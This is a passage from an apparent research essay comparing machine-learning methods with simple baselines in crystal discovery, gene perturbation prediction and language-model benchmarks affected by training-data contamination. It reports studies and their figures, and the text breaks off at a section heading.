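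*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative models with two older approaches. Random enumeration picks one of 1,783 known crystal structures, fills it with three to five random elements, and keeps the result if the electric charges can balance. Ion exchange starts from a known stable compound and replaces one or more of its elements with elements that often take the same place in known crystals. For example, it can turn calcium titanate (CaTiO₃) into strontium titanate (SrTiO₃). Ion exchange resembles AddCarbon, but its edits follow patterns found in experimental data.

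They collected 500 new materials from each method and calculated their energies. A material counted as new if it was absent from the Materials Project, a public database of about 153,000 compounds. The table's "nearly stable" column covers all materials with an energy within 100 millielectronvolts per atom of the stability limit, including the stable ones.

| Method | Stable | Nearly stable | New, as a share of all output | New type of structure |
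|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 58.4% | 72.4% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 17.8% | 91.8% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 12.8% | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.2% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 8.2% |
| Random enumeration | 1.4% | 8.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Ion exchange produced about three times as many stable materials as the best generative model. It repeated known materials more often but still produced more new stable ones, at 6.7 per 100 attempts compared with 2.8 for MatterGen. These rates are the share of output that is new multiplied by the share of new materials that are stable. The generative models were not clearly better than random enumeration at producing fully stable materials. MatterGen produced 15 and random enumeration produced 7, a difference that could be due to chance. MatterGen's advantage is clearer among nearly stable materials.

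Previous work had reported higher success rates, about 38% for MatterGen and 14% for CDVAE, but had counted nearly stable materials as stable. Szymanski and Bartel attribute the discrepancy mainly to this looser definition. It accounts for most of CDVAE's gap, but MatterGen still reached only 17.8% under it, perhaps partly because they had retrained the model on a smaller dataset. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) proposes shared rules for evaluating crystal generators, which would make such figures easier to compare.

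Ion exchange had an advantage in data because its substitution rules come from a database of experimental crystal structures, while the generative models in the table learned from 45,231 structures in the Materials Project. Training MatterGen on more data raised its share of stable materials to 5.4%, still well below ion exchange's 9.2%.

Only the generative models could produce new types of structure, because both baselines reuse known ones. About 8% of CDVAE's new materials and 7% of MatterGen's matched no known type. The four models together produced only about 91 such materials, and none were stable. At each model's usual rate, about two would have been stable, and zero would occur by chance about one time in eight. The stronger evidence against the new structures is that most were far above the stability limit.

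Szymanski and Bartel also searched for materials with particular properties, using FTCP as the only generative model. One target was a band gap of about 3 electronvolts. A material's band gap affects how it conducts electricity and absorbs light. Of FTCP's new materials, 61.4% were within 0.5 electronvolts of the target, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange, even though it started from known materials with the right band gap, and 11.2% for random enumeration. FTCP was clearly better at matching the band gap, but only 3.0% of its materials were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange. If stability and band gap were unrelated, about 1.8% of FTCP's materials and 5.7% of those from ion exchange would have both.

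FTCP had no such advantage when the target was extreme resistance to compression, which few known materials have. It succeeded 9.2% of the time, about the same as ion exchange at 8.6%. The best result, 15.4%, came from random enumeration followed by a neural network that predicted each candidate's resistance and discarded the weak ones.

A similar filter for stability changed the main ranking. CHGNet, a neural network that estimates a material's energy within seconds, removed candidates it predicted to be unstable. The share of stable materials among the rest rose to 22.4% for FTCP and 17.0% for CrystaLLM, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange and 7.6% for random enumeration. MatterGen and CDVAE gained less and stayed below 9%, possibly because their more unusual materials were unlike those CHGNet had trained on. Ion exchange was the best of these methods without the filter, but FTCP was better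 with it. The filter also raised random enumeration from 1.4% to 7.6%, a higher share than any generative model reached without it. Comparing a filtered generative model with an unfiltered baseline would have credited the model with a gain that came from the filter.

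## Predicting gene perturbations against the average and the sum

Biologists measure a gene's activity in a cell by counting the RNA that the cell makes from it. In a perturbation experiment, they use CRISPR tools to turn one or two genes up or down, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. These experiments can point to drug targets, but nobody can run all of them, because the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes form about 200 million pairs. A model that could predict the results of untested experiments would help laboratories choose which ones to run.

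Single-cell foundation models train on RNA measurements from millions of cells. Several groups expected them to learn how genes relate, as language models learn how words relate from large amounts of text, and so to predict what happens when one gene changes. The developers of two of these models, scGPT and scFoundation, claimed that their models could predict the effects of perturbations.

### Pairs of genes and the additive baseline

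Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep-learning models (GEARS and CPA). The data came from an experiment on leukemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all 100 single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

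For each gene whose activity is measured, the additive baseline, or sum of known effects, predicts:

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

All activities are logarithms. Suppose one unit means a doubling, and a gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is turned up and 6 when B is turned up. The baseline predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 when both are turned up. Without the logarithms, A multiplies the gene's activity by four and B by two, so the baseline predicts that together they multiply it by eight. The baseline uses no data on pairs, whereas the models had trained on 62 pairs.

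All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline on the main measure, the distance between the predicted and real activity of the 1,000 most active genes. They also did worse on the genes that changed most, and on the correlation between predicted and real changes.

Mishandling the models is an unlikely explanation. The researchers asked the models' developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA less accurate, so the researchers kept the original version. The researchers also supplied UCE and scBERT with the true activity of the perturbed genes after the perturbation, which could have given the two models an unfair advantage.

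### Finding genetic interactions

The sum is a strong baseline because most effects in these data add up. Across the 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, only 5,035 of 124,000 values (about 4%) differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. Biologists call these differences genetic interactions. A model with a higher average error than the sum could still be useful if it found these interactions, which the sum cannot do because it always predicts that there are none.

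Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed from the sum by more than a threshold. They then varied the threshold and compared the share of real interactions the model found with the share of false alarms.

The baseline for this test predicted that the perturbation would change nothing. In the example above, it predicts 5 where the sum is 8, and the gap of 3 counts as a predicted interaction. The baseline therefore flags the genes with the largest expected responses. Some of these flags are correct because a combined effect is often smaller than the sum, which biologists call buffering. Buffering accounted for 2.3% of all values, and synergy, where the combined effect exceeds the sum, accounted for 0.6%.

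No model found interactions better than this no-change baseline. The models mostly predicted buffering interactions. They rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly. Two hemoglobin genes appeared among the top predictions of many models because five of the seven models predicted almost no change in them, even though both genes responded strongly to single perturbations. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction for every perturbation.

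### Genes never perturbed in training

If nobody has perturbed a gene before, there is no measured effect to add. For these cases, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the average baseline, which predicts the mean activity across all the perturbations in the training data, whichever gene is perturbed. They also used a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of measured activities, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. W holds the learned weights, and b is the average. The linear model is the average plus a correction, which is similar for perturbed genes with similar descriptions.

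On three datasets, no deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline. The researchers then put the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned into the linear model. This version beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model that took its descriptions from the training data alone. The only approach that consistently beat all others was a linear model that took its descriptions of the perturbed genes from a separate perturbation dataset. Data on other perturbations improved predictions much more than data on millions of ordinary cells.

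Earlier papers had used baselines that were easier to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, a linear model of gene regulation and a prediction of no change, but not with the average. CPA's developers had not designed it for unseen genes. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's tests appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene.

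### Why the average scores well

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern and looked for its cause. They compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with the average on ten datasets, measuring the correlation between the predicted and real changes from untreated cells. For unseen single-gene perturbations, the average had the highest correlation on all ten.

Their explanation is that many perturbations change cells in the same way. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Many of the perturbations damage chromosomes, and cells of this type tend to stop dividing in response. A model can score well by learning this shared reaction without learning what any particular gene does.

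Suppose every perturbation raises gene 1 by 4 and lowers gene 2 by 4. Each perturbation also raises one of genes 3, 4 and 5 by 1, and all three responses are equally common. For a perturbation that raises gene 3, the true changes are 4, −4, 1, 0 and 0, while the average predicts 4, −4, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. The correlation between them is 0.99, even though the average gives the same prediction for all three kinds of perturbation.

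Viñas Torné and colleagues instead measured changes from the average perturbed cell, which removes the shared reaction. On this measure, predicting unseen perturbations was much harder than it had appeared from the usual scores, although some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

They also tested pairs, using a baseline that averages the two single-gene profiles. Its correlation was 11% higher than that of GEARS, the best of the models. When both genes are in the training data, this baseline predicts exactly half the change that the additive baseline predicts. Correlation ignores scale, so the two baselines have the same correlation.

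### Calibrating a metric with two controls

Researchers at Shift Bioscience, a British company that uses such models to look for drug targets, argued that the metrics were at fault. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified two problems, one of which was the reaction that perturbed cells share. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the average scored better when this shared difference from untreated cells was larger, with a correlation of 0.54.

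The other problem was that most perturbations change few genes. Suppose a perturbation moves 10 of 1,000 genes by 2 units from the average and leaves the rest at the average. Predicting the average is wrong only on those 10, so its mean squared error is 0.04. A model that captures the entire response by getting those 10 exactly right, but misses each of the other 990 by 0.25, has a higher error of 0.062.

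Mejia and colleagues proposed an error measure that gives more weight to the genes that distinguish a perturbation from the others. If all the weight were on the 10 genes in the example, the average would have an error of 4 and the model an error of 0.

To check whether a metric works, they scored two predictions whose quality they already knew. The average served as a negative control, since it contains nothing specific to any perturbation. For the positive control, called a technical duplicate, they randomly split the cells that had received a given perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other. If the duplicate scores no better than the average on a metric, that metric can't detect a good model.

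The duplicate is a noisy control when there are few cells. With 60 cells, each half has 30. If a gene's activity varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 30 cells has a random error of about 0.18. The average therefore predicts better than the duplicate for every gene that the perturbation moves less than 0.18 from the average, even though the duplicate comes from the right cells. Mixing the two predictions reduces the noise. For a gene that moves by 0.18, an equal mixture has half the avoidable squared error of either prediction alone.

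*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a new positive control, the interpolated duplicate, whose name suggests a mixture of this kind. It also introduced the dynamic range fraction, which measures how well a metric is calibrated. When the metric is an error, a perfect prediction scores 0. If, for example, the average scores 10 and the positive control scores 9, the gap between them is only a tenth of the range from the average to a perfect score, so the metric has little room to show that a model has improved. If the positive control scores 3, the gap is 70% of the range.

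Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, Miller and colleagues found that mean squared error and the correlation between predicted and actual changes from untreated cells were often poorly calibrated. Weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better calibrated. A rank-based metric measures whether a prediction is closer to the true result of its own perturbation than to the results of other perturbations, so a model that predicts the same result for every perturbation can do no better than chance. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model.

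The weighted metrics also have problems. In the example with all the weight on 10 genes, a model that predicted a change of 2 in all 1,000 genes would get a perfect score, despite 990 false alarms. Real weights are less extreme, but they also penalize false alarms only lightly. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) similarly object to scoring only the genes that changed most, since this leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, points out that the weights depend on which perturbations the evaluator uses to calculate them. Including the test perturbations leaks information about the answers, while using only the training perturbations makes scores from different splits hard to compare.

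### Whether the reply answers the additive result

Miller and colleagues give a good reason to distrust the average's high scores, but their reply is much weaker on gene pairs, where they report that deep-learning models surpassed the additive baseline only "in some cases". Their title refers to uninformative baselines, but the sum is informative because it uses the measured effects of both genes and makes a different prediction for each pair.

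The two problems with the metrics do not explain the sum's success either. A shared reaction can make the sum less accurate. If every perturbation raises a stress gene by 1, and a pair also raises it by 1, the sum wrongly predicts 2. The small number of responding genes does not explain the success, since the sum also won when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored only the genes that had changed most. Better calibration of error measures also does not affect the interaction test, in which the models did no better than a prediction of no change.

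Newer results on pairs are mixed. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. They found that foundation models still underestimated synergy after fine-tuning, and that PerturbNet, a different kind of model, was best at identifying which genes a pair would change. Their listed baselines were averages, linear regression and small neural networks, so the study does not establish that PerturbNet beats the sum. Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* reports that its model TxPert outperforms existing models on pairs. Seven existing models had lost to the sum in 2025, however, so that comparison alone does not show that TxPert beats the sum.

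However, a laboratory can use the sum only if it has measured the effect of perturbing each gene alone. A model could be useful for pairs that lack one of these measurements, even if it never beats the sum on the others.

### Newer tests on unseen genes

For single-gene perturbations, some methods now beat the average, though most of the successful ones are simple. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets. They scored only the 50 to 200 genes that changed most, so the many unchanged genes could not raise the average's score. The table gives the correlation with the real changes and the mean squared error.

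| Method | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with gene functions | 0.548 | 0.127 |
| Random forest with scFoundation's gene descriptions | 0.519 | 0.118 |
| Average of training perturbations | 0.489 | 0.124 |
| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 0.477 | 0.143 |
| Linear regression with scFoundation's gene descriptions | 0.460 | 0.123 |
| GEARS | 0.452 | 0.165 |
| No change | 0.332 | 0.146 |
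| Large Perturbation Model | 0.267 | 0.251 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. With scFoundation's descriptions of genes, it beat the average on both measures, so pretraining contributed something. It reduced the error only slightly, with a skill of about 0.05 against the average. The random forest that used a public database of gene functions had the best correlation but a slightly larger error than the average. GEARS and the Large Perturbation Model had larger errors than a prediction of no change. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might have improved some of these results.

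The no-change prediction also revealed a fault in a popular way of checking which genes a model predicts will change. Many models predict one profile per perturbation, and the evaluation software copies it once for each real cell before running a significance test. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, copying makes the test statistic about 7.6 times as large without adding information. As a result, the test found significant changes in 69% of cases for the no-change prediction. One likely reason is that most cells show no RNA from a typical gene, so the mean across control cells is higher than the value in most individual cells.

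Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They work at GenBio AI, which develops foundation models for biology. They tested more than 600 models. On the leukemia data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for pairs, they too found no clear benefit from foundation models. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models clearly beat the simple baselines. More data also helped machine learning overtake exponential smoothing in the M5 forecasting competition.

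Cole and colleagues estimated the minimum error that any model would have because of experimental noise. In one cell line, their best method closed 77% of the gap between the average's error and that minimum. They used an ordinary, unweighted error measure, so clearly beating the average did not require a new metric.

The method predicted the effects of perturbing an unseen gene by averaging the measured effects for the most similar genes in the training data. The choice of foundation model determined which genes counted as similar. The ten best similarity measures all used existing biological knowledge, such as databases of protein interactions or written descriptions of genes. Some models trained on RNA from single cells, including scGPT, did worse than these but clearly better than a simple statistical summary of the untreated cells. Others, such as Geneformer, ranked below that summary.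 With the best similarity measure, the method also matched or beat GEARS and three more elaborate generative methods.

The benefit did not clearly extend to drugs. When Cole and colleagues predicted how strongly each gene would respond to an unseen drug, no method convincingly beat the negative controls. Some methods beat them at the easier task of predicting which genes would respond.

The accuracy of a lookup depends on how well it finds similar perturbations. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), GEARS's predictions had a correlation of 0.076 with the real changes, compared with 0.267 for the average. A lookup that used GEARS to find similar perturbations reached 0.211. An oracle lookup reached 0.592, so the training data contained useful matches that GEARS could not identify.

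In the ICLR workshop paper *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested a version of the task in which the answer is a category, such as whether a gene's activity goes up or down. Their majority-vote baseline predicts each gene's most common outcome in the training data, whichever gene is perturbed. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks but did far worse on the complete, unfiltered data. A model with 75% accuracy on a curated benchmark might therefore have learned only how each gene usually responds. On the unfiltered data, a nearest-neighbor lookup matched methods that use large language models.

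Even when a model beats the average, its accuracy may depend on how similar the response is to those in its training data. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) combined three foundation models with the same prediction method and found that predictions became less reliable as the true response moved farther from the nearest training response (rank correlation 0.88). Users don't know the true response in advance, but measuring the distance from the predicted response works nearly as well (0.81). A laboratory could use that distance to decide which predictions to trust and which perturbations to test.

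## Language-model benchmarks and look-alike training questions

Question-answering systems in 2020 learned the task from public sets of questions and answers, so researchers could use a lookup baseline to measure how much of a system's score could come from copying. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel did this in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) for three popular tests of factual knowledge: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

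No question appeared word for word in both the training and test parts of a dataset, but 58% to 72% of the test answers were also the answer to some training question. Different questions can share an answer, such as "David Bowie", so Lewis and his colleagues took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and looked for training questions with the same meaning. They found a match for 28% to 34% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, one test question was "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training counterpart had "does" in place of "plays".

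One lookup baseline compared the words in the questions, and a second used a neural network to compare their meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Same question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (reads 100 Wikipedia passages) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (reads Wikipedia passages) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
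| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by meaning | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup by words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART scored no higher than the lookup by meaning and followed the same pattern in every column, so its result is no evidence that it did more than memorize questions and answers. FiD was barely ahead of the lookup on repeated questions, but it answered a third of the questions in the last column, which a lookup can never answer. Without the repeated questions, FiD's score would fall from 51% to about 41%, so the headline score overstated how well it would do on new questions. The lookup's score would fall to about 3%, widening FiD's lead from 25 points to about 38, so the original lead understated how much FiD could do beyond copying.

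Memorization doesn't explain the whole drop between columns. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in the training set, so the last column contains more obscure questions. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues later separated new questions into those that combine familiar elements in a new way and those about people or things absent from the training set.

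### Why the check is harder for current models

The lookup for Natural Questions had to search about 79,000 training questions. Current language models train on trillions of words, and most developers keep the data secret. An evaluator with the data would still have to decide what counts as a match. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes four types of contamination:

- **Direct:** the training data contains the test question and its answer.
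- **Derivative:** the training data contains the source from which someone wrote the question.
- **Temporal:** the question asks for a prediction, but the model trained on data from after the event.
- **Distributional:** the question is new, but it follows a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning.

Keeping a test secret prevents only the direct type, which is also the type developers look for when they search their training data for word sequences from a test.

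The closest thing to a lookup baseline for a whole training corpus is a program that predicts the next word by copying. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built one. The program takes the end of a text, finds the longest stretch of it that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts which words came next:

probability of a word = (occurrences of the stretch followed by that word) ÷ (occurrences of the stretch)

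Suppose the last nine words of a text never occur together in the corpus, but the last eight occur five times and are followed by "College" four of those times. The program then gives "College" a probability of 0.8.

With a corpus of 360 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the program predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents. A conventional version that used only the previous four tokens predicted 29%. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched the corpus, accuracy was above 75%. The researchers had first removed documents from the corpus that overlapped heavily with the test documents, to keep the program from copying the test documents themselves.

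A language model's accuracy at predicting the next word should therefore be compared with about 47%, not zero. But the program is a weak baseline for benchmark questions, because it is good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names but poor at recalling facts, and it finds only short matches for a reworded question. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that counts of related phrase pairs in the training data explained language models' behavior better than the longest match did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that uses the same kind of index to find passages in a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. OLMoTrace can identify quotations, but not an answer that the model learned from a differently worded source.

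### Equivalent questions in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, instead searched for matches in meaning, using the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the first would be enough to solve the second. For example, one test problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program for the same task. They call training on such items soft contamination.

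The researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's initial training data and all the data from its later training stages. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the texts were in meaning, and took the 100 closest matches to each test problem from each of five datasets. One language model then judged whether each match was equivalent to the test problem, and a stronger one checked the matches the first had accepted.

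The search found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard methods for removing test items from training data would have missed most of these equivalents. For CodeForces, the most effective method caught 6.5% of the equivalent pairs, and all the methods together caught 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together caught 0.6%.

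Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some pairs that humans considered equivalent. But wrongly accepted pairs can inflate the figures, since one accepted pair is enough to count a problem as having an equivalent. If the judges wrongly accepted one pair in 200, about 39% of problems with no real equivalent would get a false one among 100 matches. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs, and the paper gives no such rate for the two judges together. The results for the single closest match, about 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces, are less affected by this problem. The MBPP finding is therefore solid, but the true figure for CodeForces could be well below 76%.

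The search also found ordinary contamination. Olmo 3's training data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-grid benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

### What training on equivalents does to a score

Finding an equivalent of a benchmark question in the training data doesn't show that the equivalent raised the model's score. To test whether equivalents raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and further trained Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the questions in one half, with worked answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark.

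The table shows percent accuracy on MBPP and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that test reasoning. The researchers made the MuSR equivalents by writing new stories around the same logical structure, and the MuSR row shows the version with the largest gain. The related benchmarks were True Detective, another set of mysteries, and HumanEval, another set of programming exercises.

| Further training | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | True Detective | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
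|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Equivalents | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items that were not equivalents | – | 68.6 | 25.1 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on equivalents of half the questions raised accuracy by about 22 points, and the gain was as large on the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, an improvement that extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A lookup can't produce the gain on the other half, because the training items didn't contain those answers. The model had learned something it could apply to new murder mysteries of the same type.

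The evidence that the gain was shallow is much weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, so its score may have stayed flat only because the test was too hard to show an improvement. MBPP had a better comparison, and the gain did carry over there. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. Each of these scores has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain on the other half of MBPP could be due to chance, but the 12-point gain on HumanEval is less likely to be.

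The control with similar items is also less informative than it looks. It was meant to test whether training on the same topic would be enough, and it made little difference on either benchmark. But the researchers had found nothing like a MuSR mystery in the data they searched, so even the most similar items were a different kind of text. A stronger control would have used new murder mysteries in the MuSR format with different logical structures. The equal gains on both halves suggest that training on those would also have raised scores, which would mean the benefit came from practice with the format rather than from equivalence to particular test questions.

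ZebraLogic was an exception to the pattern. Training on exact copies of test questions raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on the trained half and to 43.4% on the other half. Equivalent questions barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were equivalents, which is 4 in 10,000 training items per test problem. They mixed MuSR equivalents into ordinary training data at that rate and trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

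The rate is realistic for a single MBPP problem but probably high for most benchmarks, because basic programming exercises have unusually many equivalents. Because 125 mysteries each had four equivalents, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. The experiment shows that a modest number of look-alikes can raise a small model's score by 10 points, but not that they raised any particular model's published score.

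### How much stored text adds

Another approach is to give a model relevant text during the test and measure how much its score improves. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built CompactDS, a searchable collection of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and other text. The system finds the passages closest to a question and places them before it. This raised scores by 11% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; 34% on MMLU Pro, a harder version; 26% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and 14% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40 to 50 would count as 25%.

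In the 2025 version of the study, Lyu and colleagues reported gains of 14% on GPQA and 19% on MATH, and compared Llama models of two sizes. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent with and without ten retrieved passages.

| Test | 8 billion parameters, without | With | 70 billion parameters, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 60.2 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
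| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The larger model gained about half as much on MMLU Pro and MATH, and retrieval lowered its score on GPQA. It may have already known what the passages contained or reasoned well enough not to need them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Size isn't the only factor, since QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on the hardest part of GPQA.

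When Lyu and colleagues used Google Search instead of their own collection, the small model's score rose by 4.2 points on MMLU and 6.6 on MMLU Pro. After they deleted every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the test question, the gains fell to 1.6 and 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement had depended on paragraphs that repeated part of the question. A similar filter on sources in their own collection made only a slight difference on these tests, and scores on MATH went up.

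Such filters miss reworded questions here too. One GPQA question asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state in the atmosphere of Sirius. The system retrieved a worked solution to a similar problem about the first excited state. That solution contains most of the method, but a student would still need to adapt it.

Lyu and colleagues also estimated an upper limit by choosing, from 100 retrieved passages, the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. With these, the small model averaged 71.2% on MMLU, MMLU Pro and a set of standardized exams, slightly above the large model's 70.1% without retrieval. The limit is probably too high, because selecting passages this way also favors those that pushed the model towards the correct answer by chance.

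In all these tests a model read the passages and worked out an answer, so the results don't show how well copying alone would have done. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared copying alone with a current model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received the records of three similar training runs and had to predict how the rest of a language model's training run would go. The lookup baseline took the last value observed in the new run and added the average later change from the same three records. The baseline's error was twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.5 times.

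For a fair comparison, the baseline had to use the same records as the model. On initial training runs, copying from the records had a skill score of 0.72, while GPT-5.6 Sol without them had 0.67. An evaluator comparing only those scores would have concluded that copying was better. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the records would have shown that they helped the model, but not whether it did more than copy them.

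### New and altered questions

When the training data is secret, an evaluator can use questions newer than the model, as in the tests of time-series models on later data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models to estimate probabilities for yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting site. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small models that run on a personal computer. On 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training data ended, the gap was 8.9%.

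Many of the commercial models had more recent training data, which could have included some outcomes that the small models had to predict. That probably explains much of the difference. But the newer questions may also have been harder for every model to predict, which would have narrowed the gap even without contamination.

Other comparisons of older and newer questions have had conflicting results. *The Illusion of Mastery* (ICLR Blogposts) notes that GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model did considerably worse on programming problems published after their training. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their training data as on older ones, though there were only three newer questions for GPT-5.4.

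*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) explains why even a larger sample may not settle whether a benchmark is contaminated. GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 74.4% for earlier periods and 72.8% for later ones, a difference well within the range of chance. The paper still does not call its benchmark free of contamination, because the periods differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and a developer's stated cutoff date does not show which documents were used in training. A new question can also be equivalent to an old one, which can't be detected from its publication date.

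Altering a question avoids some of these problems because the original serves as the comparison. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Models could solve simpler questions about the same family, so they could handle the arithmetic and the relationships separately. The models tested are now old, but the method needs no access to training data and keeps the difficulty the same.

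A newer test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran it on two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The drops of 13 and 16 points are consistent with familiarity with the original tasks, but an added requirement also gives a program one more way to fail. A control with unfamiliar tasks, altered in the same way, would show how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty.

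The two models still solved most of the altered tasks. Lookup does not explain how frontier models can now solve new problems, including mathematics problems that had been open for decades. It can still explain part of a particular score, or part of the gap between two models.

### How much of a score leaked questions explain

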